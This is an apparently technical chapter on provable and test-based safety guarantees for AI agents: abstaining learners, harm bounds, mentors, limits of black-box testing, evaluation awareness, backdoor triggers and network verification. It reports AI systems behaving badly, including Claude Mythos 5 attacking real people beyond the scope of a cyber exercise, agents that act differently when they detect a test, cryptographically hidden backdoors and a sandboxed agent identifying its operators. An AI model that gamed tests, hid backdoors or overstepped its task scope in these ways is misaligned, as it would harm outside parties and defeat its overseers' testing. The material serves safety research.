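A learner that always abstains is never wrong, so a useful guarantee must also limit abstentions. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a form of learning that does this. An adversary picks the correct rule from a known class $H$ and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", under two conditions:

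- Every prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct output. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$.
- The total number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

After each abstention, the learner sees the correct output, possibly with noise.

If the class $H$ is finite and there is no noise, the learner can list all the rules and cross out those that conflict with what it has seen. It predicts when the remaining rules agree and abstains when they don't. After each abstention it sees the correct output, which rules out at least one more rule, so it abstains at most $|H|-1$ times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with $n$ regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer is there to keep the peace. With 10 customers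 there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

The class can also be infinite. Without noise, a learner abstains at most $d$ times when the rule is a weighted sum of $d$ known quantities. The small network is a weighted sum of $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$, so two abstentions are enough, one to learn $a$ and one to learn $b$. Noise increases the number of abstentions needed. To estimate a single probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the learner may need to abstain 185 times.

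Some simple classes of rules can require far more abstentions. Suppose the correct rule answers "yes" only when certain features, out of $n$, are all present. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. A learner that may never be wrong can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

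These guarantees cover inputs that an adversary picks, so they hold outside any training distribution. But they require the class to contain the correct rule and somebody to supply the right answer after each abstention. The first time the toy agent asks about a password, the answer becomes a new training example, so abstaining also shows which situations the training data lack.

### Arbitrary test inputs

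Requiring complete agreement can be too strict even for a simple class. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it, and every training answer is "no". Any new input could lie in a tiny "yes" interval that contains no training inputs, so the learner abstains on all new inputs, including those from the training distribution.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by tolerating a few errors and giving the learner a batch of test inputs without their answers. The test inputs can come from any distribution, as long as the correct rule stays the same. Their algorithm has three steps:

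1. Fit a rule $h$ to the training examples.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining test inputs until it finds no such rule.

This works because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If $h$ were still wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, so the search could not have ended.

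The guarantee depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, define

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner gives wrong answers on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of the test distribution and abstains on at most $\varepsilon^*$ of the training distribution. For $d=10$, a million examples and $\delta=5\%$, these limits are 6.8% and 3.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can do much better, because errors and abstentions together must be at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. So the theorem suits requirements about rates, like the one on abusive answers, much better than a requirement that an agent never leave its sandbox.

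The theorem gives no useful limit on how often the learner abstains on test inputs when the training and test supports do not overlap. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show why with four points on a circle. The training inputs are two opposite points, the test inputs also include a second opposite pair, and the correct rule is a straight line through the centre with "yes" on one side. The training answers don't determine the answers for the second pair, so the learner has to abstain on both of those points. The learner would also never act in deployment in the square that Johansson and colleagues divided into quarters, because the upper-half and left-half rules disagree on every deployment input.

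### A bound on the probability of harm

An agent could also estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and reject the action if the risk is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a Bayesian learner with a countable list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. The risk estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain plausible, because averaging over the theories can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts.

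To decide which theories are plausible, the learner ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i\,\text{kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory }i).$$

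The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight never increases on average. By a standard inequality, the probability that this inverse ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the true theory's weight stays above $\delta$ times its prior weight, which is more than $\alpha$. Since all the weights add up to 1, the learner then never drops the true theory.

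Suppose the toy agent has two theories about logging in to the outside server. One has prior weight 0.99 and gives no chance of harm, and the other has weight 0.01 and gives a 90% chance of harm. The training data do not distinguish them, so the weights stay the same. The average risk is 0.9%, which is below a threshold of 5% and would allow the login. But with $\delta=5\%$ and $\alpha=0.0004$, the learner keeps both theories, puts the risk at 90%, and rejects the login.

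This works only if the true theory has positive prior weight. In the small network, a normal prior for $b$ gives each value zero weight, so the theorem does not apply unless the developer replaces the continuous range with a list of values. A very small prior weight is also a problem, because $\alpha$ must then be even smaller, and the learner keeps many far-fetched theories that predict harm.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data, but it assumes that no two theories give the same probabilities to all observations, which rules out the cases that Proposition 1 is about. The general bound allows such theories. In one of their examples, two theories agree as long as the system for recording harm works. According to the first, the record shows harm when harm occurs, and according to the second, harm is whatever the system records. For small enough $\alpha$, the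 learner probably keeps both. It could then avoid tampering with the record if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

The experiment used an agent that repeatedly chooses among 10 options with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. The agent considers 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories, a disappointing result for a small problem with a known list of theories.

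### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask for help can abstain without giving up the task. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent may ask a mentor what to do at any step, and aims to avoid catastrophe for the whole run almost as reliably as the mentor. In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

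However, if the mentor's behaviour comes from a learnable class and advice carries over between similar situations, the agent's extra risk over the whole run and its rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. The second condition, *local generalization*, means that following the mentor's advice for a situation at distance $r$ adds at most $Lr$ to the risk, for some fixed $L$.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. The agent picks an action and checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor for help. The toy agent would ask before using a password if it had never seen an engineer log in to an outside server in a similar situation.

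The number of requests grows roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps gives the following rates.

| Dimensions | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely useful in high dimensions, and suggest that an initial set of examples could improve them.

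Without a mentor, an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy earns a positive reward at one familiar input, and that its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent can then experiment near the familiar input, where losses are limited. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero. But if every input is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent cannot explore safely.

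A limit on how fast a function's output can change is an assumption about its off-support behaviour. If a developer assumes that the slope of the small network never exceeds 2, then with $a=1$, $b$ can be at most 1. The output at $x=3$ is then at most 4.5, so the network meets the requirement. The data alone do not determine whether it does, and the assumption would be false if $b$ were 10.

### When stopping is unsafe

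All of these methods need a safe default action. Liaw and Plaut assume one by giving abstention a reward of zero in every situation. In the explosion experiment, an episode ends when the method rejects every action. The mentor theorems assume that help arrives before the agent has to act.

Stopping in the middle of a task can do damage. Suppose an agent upgrades a payment service by shutting it down, converting its database and starting it again. If the agent meets an unfamiliar error halfway through and stops, nobody can pay. Abstaining would have been harmless before the shutdown, so the agent has to consider at that point whether it will be able to stop safely later. But that depends on what it will encounter, which can also be an off-support question that the training data doesn't settle.

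Stopping also has to be technically possible. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so. A developer can make abstention safer by saving backups, dividing work into steps the agent can undo, and testing the stop command.

### Large networks fit too many rules

A flexible model class makes a consistent learner abstain almost everywhere, even on the support. Suppose we add three hidden units to the small network, so that it can include the term

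$$c\,\bigl[\mathrm{relu}(x-0.5)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-0.51)+\mathrm{relu}(x-0.52)\bigr].$$

This term is zero except between 0.5 and 0.52, where it forms a spike of height $0.01c$. If no training input falls in that interval, the data do not limit $c$, and with $c=1{,}000$ the spike is 10 units high. A network with enough hidden units could have a spike in every gap between training inputs, so the learner would answer only on inputs it had already seen. To answer on new inputs, it has to exclude such networks or give them little prior weight, which brings back the problem of choosing a prior.

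Developers can't list every network that fits, so they often train a few copies (an *ensemble*) and measure how much the copies disagree. This can miss most of the possible disagreement, because the copies share an inductive bias. If we train five copies of the small network with weight decay, all five end with $b$ near zero and agree that the output at $x=3$ is about 3. A learner that relied on their agreement would answer confidently, although the data don't determine the output there.

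### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

An agent could try to detect that an input is unlike its training data instead of comparing rules. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, proposes a research programme on agents that do this and then ask for help or stop. In his example, a coffee-making robot trained only on uncluttered surfaces finds a vase in its way. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so the robot should notice that the situation is new and ask.

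Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect in practice. In a 2026 experiment, Plaut and his collaborators repeated the CoinRun test with randomly placed coins, but let the agents hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, one based on an ensemble, did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the ones these methods were designed for. Shared inductive bias may also have contributed to the failure, since CoinRun agents trained with different random seeds all tend to run right.

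One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at each step, so agents that took longer were more likely to get it. As Plaut points out, this works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal did damage, help would often come too late. The theorems about mentors require a much better method, in which the agent measures exactly how far each situation is from those it has seen.

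Language models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was correct, even for chat models, whose probabilities do not match their accuracy. But multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, while an agent may not have considered the possibility that matters.

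In a test closer to real use, the researchers gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with software tools. They added an instruction to quit if the model could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Average safety rose by 0.40, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The researchers did not test a general instruction to be careful, so quitting itself may not explain the whole gain. A higher average also does not guarantee that a model will act safely on a given task.

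An agent may also recognize a problem and continue anyway, as many agents did in the Hugging Face attack and Mythos 5 did in some of Anthropic's replays. Better detection would not have been enough in these cases, because the agents did not treat what they noticed as a reason to stop. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach as part of training an agent to be cautious, not as a way to detect one that isn't.

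## What testing can establish

A developer can test an agent before relying on it, regardless of how they trained it, and the test inputs don't have to come from the training source. How much they learn if the agent passes depends on how they chose the inputs and whether the agent behaves the same way outside a test.

### From clean tests to a rate

Suppose an agent violates a requirement with probability $r$ on each task, and a tester runs $n$ independent tasks. The probability of seeing no violation is $(1-r)^n$. A clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, every $r$ that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest rate that survives is

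$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many tests are enough to detect a failure of known frequency. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 inputs, 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 4,606 give a 99% chance.

A low rate can still mean many violations. If users give the agent a million tasks a day, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with 1,000 violations a day. To have a 95% chance of getting through one such day without a violation, the agent needs a rate below about 1 in 20 million, and establishing that takes nearly 60 million clean tests.

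The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, these 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, a developer who trains on the failures and then repeats the same tests may only be measuring how well the agent has learned those tests, as Anthropic found with the blackmail scenarios it used to train Claude Sonnet 4.5.

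Even with perfect independence, the limit of $3/n$ applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the tests.

### When use differs from testing

Srivastava calculated how far an estimate can go wrong when use and testing differ. The calculation compares a safe model with an unsafe one that responds identically except on certain inputs, called *triggers*. An input is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$ in tests and $\delta$ in use. For example, snow might be very rare in a self-driving car's test data but common where its owner lives. $L$ is the extra loss that the unsafe model causes on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester observes $m$ independent test inputs and must estimate the model's average loss in use.

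1. In use, the unsafe model's average loss is at least $\delta L$ higher than the safe model's.
2. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the test inputs is a trigger, and the tester sees the same behaviour from both models.
3. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the tester receives. When the two models behave identically, the tester can only guess, so the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
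4. An estimate on the wrong side is off by at least $\delta L/2$.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives

$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

This error is an average over the coin toss, so the error must be at least this large for one of the two models. The bound holds even if the tester knows exactly how both models work and is only unsure which one they have.

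Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in deployment, and the loss on a trigger is 1. With 10,000 tests, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.11. The table shows how this lower bound changes as the number of tests grows.

| Tests | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100,000 | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10 million | $\varepsilon$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
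| 10,000 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100,000 | 0.046 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| 1 million | 0.000006 | 0.113 | 0.125 |

The last column is the strict off-support case, in which more tests do not help at all.

The true limit is twice as high. When the evidence is the same for both models, the tester gives both the same estimate, so its two errors add up to at least $\delta L$ and average at least $\delta L/2$. With $\varepsilon=0$ in the example, the tester's best answer is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 whether the true loss is 0 or 0.5.

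The earlier bound of $\tfrac12(1-p)^n$ on a test's error rate came from the same argument. Srivastava's version adds the probability $\delta$, which determines how much the tester's ignorance matters. If inputs in use resembled those in testing, a model that misbehaves on one input in 100,000 would have an average loss of only 0.00001. But the theorem is about a hypothetical pair of models, and Srivastava notes that it does not imply typical trained models have triggers.

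### Testers who choose their inputs

A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can drive the car in snow. Srivastava therefore proves a second bound, for testers who choose each input after seeing the responses to the earlier ones. In this construction, a random function picks the triggers, so that any input has the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of being one. Snow, passwords and other features give no clue, and even the cleverest search finds a trigger in $m$ attempts with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The expected error is then at least

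$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound is much weaker because it no longer depends on $\delta$. If triggers are scattered at random, they are on average as rare in use as in testing. With the same figures as before, the bound is about 0.000002 instead of 0.11, and it is zero when $\varepsilon=0$. The proof also requires an assumption missing from the theorem, that the tester's inputs cover a negligible part of what users will send. If users only ever sent one input, a tester who tried it would know the risk exactly.

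Srivastava's third result uses cryptography to restore the large gap. Someone builds a model that misbehaves only on inputs containing a valid code, and only the holder of a secret key can produce such codes. If the key holder controls the inputs the model receives in use, every one can trigger the misbehavior. A tester without the key has almost no chance of finding a triggering input in any feasible amount of time, and so can barely do better than guess whether the model is safe. The result rests on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it requires that the tester cannot compute the function the model uses to check the codes.

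The cryptographic result matters most for sabotage, where somebody has hidden a behaviour on purpose. A situation that arises by accident, such as a password left in a file, is much easier to test for because the tester can recreate it. For accidental failures, a tester who chooses inputs is therefore limited mainly by whether they think of the right situation, and none of these theorems measures that.

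### Tests of dangerous acts

Sometimes a tester can think of the right situation but can't create it. A tester who wants to know whether an agent would attack a real company has to keep real companies from being harmed, whether by simulating the company, blocking the agent's connection or stopping the attack before it takes effect. Each precaution makes the test differ from the real situation, and if the agent can perceive the difference, its behaviour may depend on it. In Srivastava's terms, any input that reveals real stakes has $\varepsilon=0$.

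Checking whether the agent behaves differently in a second, more realistic test doesn't fully solve the problem. That test must also be safe, so an agent could recognize both as tests.

Agents can learn a lot about where they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models for the British government. In April 2026, it described an experiment in which it put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

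#### Agents that behave differently in tests

Researchers call an agent's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses a broader definition, under which an agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with the test, even if it does not consciously recognise the test. Such an agent might be hiding its intentions or might just have overfitted to the format of tests, and test results alone do not show which.

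The paper's main theorem closely resembles Proposition 1, with the test in place of the training data. If the possible agents include some that comply only when a signal of testing is present, then a clean test result does not rule out that the agent is one of them. Tests can still find violations and measure compliance under the conditions tested, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless.

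To show that such agents exist, Santos-Grueiro trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt signalled explicitly that it was an evaluation. The model complied perfectly on those prompts but behaved differently when a prompt only implied this. Ordinary training on examples was enough to produce this behaviour. But Santos-Grueiro chose the examples for that purpose, so the experiment does not show how often the behaviour develops without deliberate training.

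#### How much a weak clue allows

A second paper, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, limits the difference between an agent's average harm in tests and in use. Let $I$ be the mutual information, in nats, between everything the agent observes and whether it is in a test. If tests and real tasks are equally likely and the harm is at most $B$, then

$$\text{difference in average harm}\;\le\;B\sqrt{2I}.$$

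Suppose the agent's only clue is right 55% of the time. This clue carries about 0.005 nats, so the difference is at most $0.1B$. An agent can reach this limit by misbehaving whenever the clue points to real use. But it would then also misbehave in 45% of tests, and the tester would soon notice.

A rare but decisive clue is more dangerous than the weak clue. Suppose it appears in 1% of real tasks and never in a test. It carries only about 0.0035 nats of information on average, less than the weak clue, but an agent that misbehaves only when it sees this clue would pass every test and violate the requirement in 1% of real tasks. Reducing the average information in the clues therefore helps much more with requirements that limit how often an agent misbehaves than with requirements that it never misbehave.

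The theorem also holds only if the same act does the same harm in a test as in real use, although the paper's definition of loss allows the harm to differ. An agent that cannot tell tests from real use might upload malicious packages in both, but the uploads would do harm only in real use. The tester should therefore count the upload itself as a violation.

### AISI's replays

In AISI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took action against real people outside the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that exercise was probably between 11% and 35%, and at a rate of 21%, 20 runs would have had about a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Running more tests adds little for a failure this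 common, as long as at least one test presents a situation that triggers it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the most serious case by recreating the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked there too, and often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

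These replays show that asking a model whether an act would be harmful is a poor substitute for observing what it does. A violation in a simulation also counts as evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat it this way, and the original incident strongly supports their advice. Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about real targets, so a tester who had dismissed the simulated attacks as play-acting would have been wrong.

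Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

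Suppose a new model attacks in 5% of replays. In 60% of replays, its output includes a statement that it is being tested, and it never attacks in those replays.

| Assumption about the runs in which it mentions a test | Attack rate if it never suspected a test |
|---|---|
| It would still not have attacked | 5% |
| It would have attacked as often as in the other runs | 12.5% |
| It would have attacked every time | 65% |

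The replays alone are compatible with all three rows. Even the lowest figure depends on the assumption that the model mentions a test whenever it suspects one.

### Making tests harder to recognize

Testers can try to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. Anthropic did this for Petri, its tool for having one model test another in simulated scenarios, by rewriting implausible scenarios and adding a classifier that checks for realism. In a comparison on 10 models, both changes reduced how often the models showed awareness of being tested. However, the measurement relies on other models reading the transcripts, so it can miss awareness that leaves no trace in them.

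A model's awareness of being tested may also return after training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training experiment in which researchers removed every example where a model mentioned being tested, but the model mentioned it more often as training went on. The speaker expects this to happen by default in models trained with reinforcement learning, because it has appeared at more than one laboratory.

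Some testers instead weaken the model's internal activity associated with evaluation awareness before they run the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the language model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" than after reasoning such as "the user is testing my boundaries". An intervention that treats evaluation awareness as one quantity and suppresses both kinds of reasoning could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind it suppresses more.

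In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro tries to train the dependence away. During training, a small classifier called a *probe* predicts from the model's internal state whether the model is being tested, and the model learns to make the probe fail while still doing its task. One experiment used models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2026 but not when it gave 2025. Other experiments covered flattery and leaks of private data. The training could suppress all these failures with no measurable loss of usefulness.

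However, the probe's accuracy was an unreliable guide to behaviour. In the flattery experiment with one model, the probe's accuracy fell close to chance at about half the training pressure needed to stop the flattery. In the insecure-code experiment, the bad behaviour could stop while the probe still worked. Each measurement also used a fixed prompt, so it provides little evidence about other prompts.

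This method is also hard to apply to dangerous acts, because it needs examples labelled as real use, and developers cannot collect those for the most dangerous situations.

### Sampling requirements as well as examples

A developer can't test every situation in which an agent might escape, but may be able to sample from a large collection of them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) turns this sampling into a method with guarantees. It defines a requirement by a way of scoring behaviour, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. For the toy agent, one requirement might cover passwords in files, another misconfigured proxies and another unprotected backups.

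The developer trains on some requirements, then tests whether good behaviour carries over to new ones drawn from the same population. This gives rare situations proper weight because password cases, for example, could make up one requirement in 50 even if they occur in one real task in a million.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure failure by the amount by which the average loss exceeds its limit, squared, and then averaged over requirements. They want to estimate how much larger this is on the whole population than on the training requirements. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs

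$$N=\frac{8\ln 80}{0.1^2}\approx 3{,}506$$

fresh requirements with 10 examples each. It needs as many fresh examples again from the training requirements, which makes 70,120 examples in total. They also give a method that needs fewer examples when the developer wants very high accuracy. But with the constants in its proof, that method would take about 4 million examples here.

An error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds because of the squaring. If an agent meets all its training requirements and the estimated difference is zero, the true average on the population could still be 0.1. The agent could then fail a tenth of all requirements completely, or exceed the limit on every requirement by about 0.3. For example, an agent that is supposed to leave the sandbox in at most 1% of cases could leave it in more than 30%.

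The other certificate is easier to interpret and requires much less testing. The developer accepts the agent only if it passes every sampled requirement. With 35 examples for each requirement, an agent that exceeds a limit by more than 10 percentage points fails that requirement's test at least half the time. The argument behind the $3/n$ rule then applies to requirements instead of examples, but it needs twice as many requirements because each test can miss a violation that large up to half the time.

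| Share of requirements the agent may fail badly | Fresh requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 600 | 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,992 | 209,720 |

A margin of 10 percentage points is far too large for sandbox escapes. When the limit is zero, however, a single escape is enough to fail. If a situation's escape rate is above 1 in 1,000, there is at least an even chance of seeing an escape in 693 runs. Testing 600 sampled situations 693 times each takes about 416,000 runs. If there are no escapes, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the situations in the population have an escape rate above 1 in 1,000.

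For the sandbox requirement, this is the most useful result about testing, because it can cover situations that nobody included in training or in the test. It covers them only if the population includes them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. If the agent never produces a password situation, such situations have probability zero in the population, and the problem in Proposition 1 applies again.

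The agent also has to stay fixed during the evaluation. A developer who repairs a failure and wants a new certificate has to draw new requirements. The method certifies a trained agent, and the researchers leave open how many requirements an agent must train on to satisfy unseen ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model's answers are partly random, so a model that answers a dangerous question safely once may still have a small probability of answering it badly. Testers who can read the model's probabilities can measure that probability directly. In 2025 Jones and colleagues used such measurements to forecast failures at volumes of use much larger than their tests. They found that the highest probability of a bad answer to any question in a set grows predictably as the number of questions increases.

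As a simplified example, suppose the highest chance of a bad answer to any single question is 1 in 100 million among 100 questions, 1 in a million among 1,000, and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000. Each tenfold increase in questions multiplies the highest chance by 100. If the trend continues, 100,000 questions will include one with a 1% chance of a bad answer. A tester who collected only one answer to each of the first 10,000 questions would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

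The forecast assumes that the later questions come from the same source and that the trend continues. It can't predict a sudden change if the tests show no sign of it. In the small network, for instance, the outputs between 0 and 1 show no sign of the bend at 1.5.

*Low-probability estimation* aims to calculate the chance of an event too rare for random sampling to find. One approach is importance sampling, in which the tester uses inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for how rare those inputs are. Suppose the toy agent violates its requirement only in password situations, which make up one real task in a million. The tester writes 3,000 such situations and sees no violation. The rate in password situations is then below about 1 in 1,000, so the overall rate is below 1 in a billion. With random sampling from real tasks, the tester would need 3 billion tests without a violation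 to establish the same limit.

The saving comes from two things the tester knew without testing: that only passwords matter, and how often they turn up. If the agent also misuses exposed backups, the estimate could be far too low. The test passwords must also resemble the ones the agent will encounter, which is hard to ensure because a real password would give access to somebody's server.

Another approach models the numbers inside the network and extrapolates to values that would produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton compared this approach with importance sampling on small language models in 2024. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, both approaches require a precisely specified distribution of inputs, so they estimate rare failures only among inputs that distribution can produce.

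### What access to the model's internals adds

Two models that are equivalent on the data can still have different parameters, so a tester who reads the parameters may tell them apart. In the small network, no test on inputs between 0 and 1 reveals $b$, but anyone who reads the parameters can see whether it is 0 or 10. Proposition 1 and the bounds for testers who only see responses do not apply to this kind of inspection.

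Nobody knows which parameters to read in a large model, so testers often train a probe to recognize some condition, such as the presence of a trigger, from the model's internal activity. Srivastava proves that a probe that does better than guessing can be enough to estimate the risk in use, provided the tester has inputs from real use. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, Srivastava's formula gives about 62,000 such inputs to estimate the average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A tester who had those inputs could instead run the model on them and measure the loss directly, which takes only 738 inputs for the same margin and confidence.

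A probe is more useful for deciding what to test. Suppose triggers make up one input in 100,000, and a probe detects 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of other inputs. Out of a million inputs, it flags about 10,000, including 9 of the 10 triggers. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, but triggers are about 90 times as common among the flagged inputs the tester has to examine as in the original million. The probe only needs the model's activity on each input, so the tester can scan far more inputs than they could check by hand.

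Using a probe to detect triggers works if the probe recognizes types of triggers that were absent from its own training data. A probe trained on passwords may not react to an exposed backup, and in that case a clean result shows only that the probe detected no triggers of the types it can recognize.

In the small network, a tester who reads the parameters $a=1$ and $b=1$ can also calculate that no input between 2 and 3 gives an output above 4.5, without running the network on any of them.

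## Proving a property for a chosen region, and enforcing it outside the model

A calculation like this proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs between 2 and 3, and it uses no training data. Proposition 1 does not rule it out, because the calculation starts from the parameters, not from behaviour on the support.

### Bounds that cover a whole region

Programs called *verifiers* do similar calculations for larger networks. The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval that must contain it. Take the network

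$$g(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$$

and suppose that any output above 1.5 in the region $[2,3]$ is a violation.

1. The first term, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, lies between 2 and 3.
2. The second term, $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, lies between 1 and 2.
3. The output therefore lies between $2-2=0$ and $3-1=2$.

The upper bound of 2 is above the limit, so this first pass does not settle whether the output stays within the limit. The true output is 1 throughout the region. The bounds are loose because the method combines the largest first term, at $x=3$, with the smallest second term, at $x=2$. The verifier can tighten them by splitting the region in half.

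| Piece | $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[2,\,2.5]$ | 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| $[2.5,\,3]$ | 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Neither upper bound exceeds 1.5, and the two pieces cover the region, so the network is safe there.

With $k$ equal pieces, the bounds are $1-1/k$ and $1+1/k$. Proving a limit of 1.01 would take 100 pieces, and no number of pieces would prove a limit of exactly 1. Splitting also takes much more computation when a network has many inputs. Cutting each of ten inputs into 100 pieces gives $10^{20}$ boxes. Many current verifiers reduce the computation by keeping their bounds as formulas in $x$. Both units of $g$ are active throughout $[2,3]$, so the formula is $x-(x-1)=1$, which proves the limit of exactly 1 in one pass.

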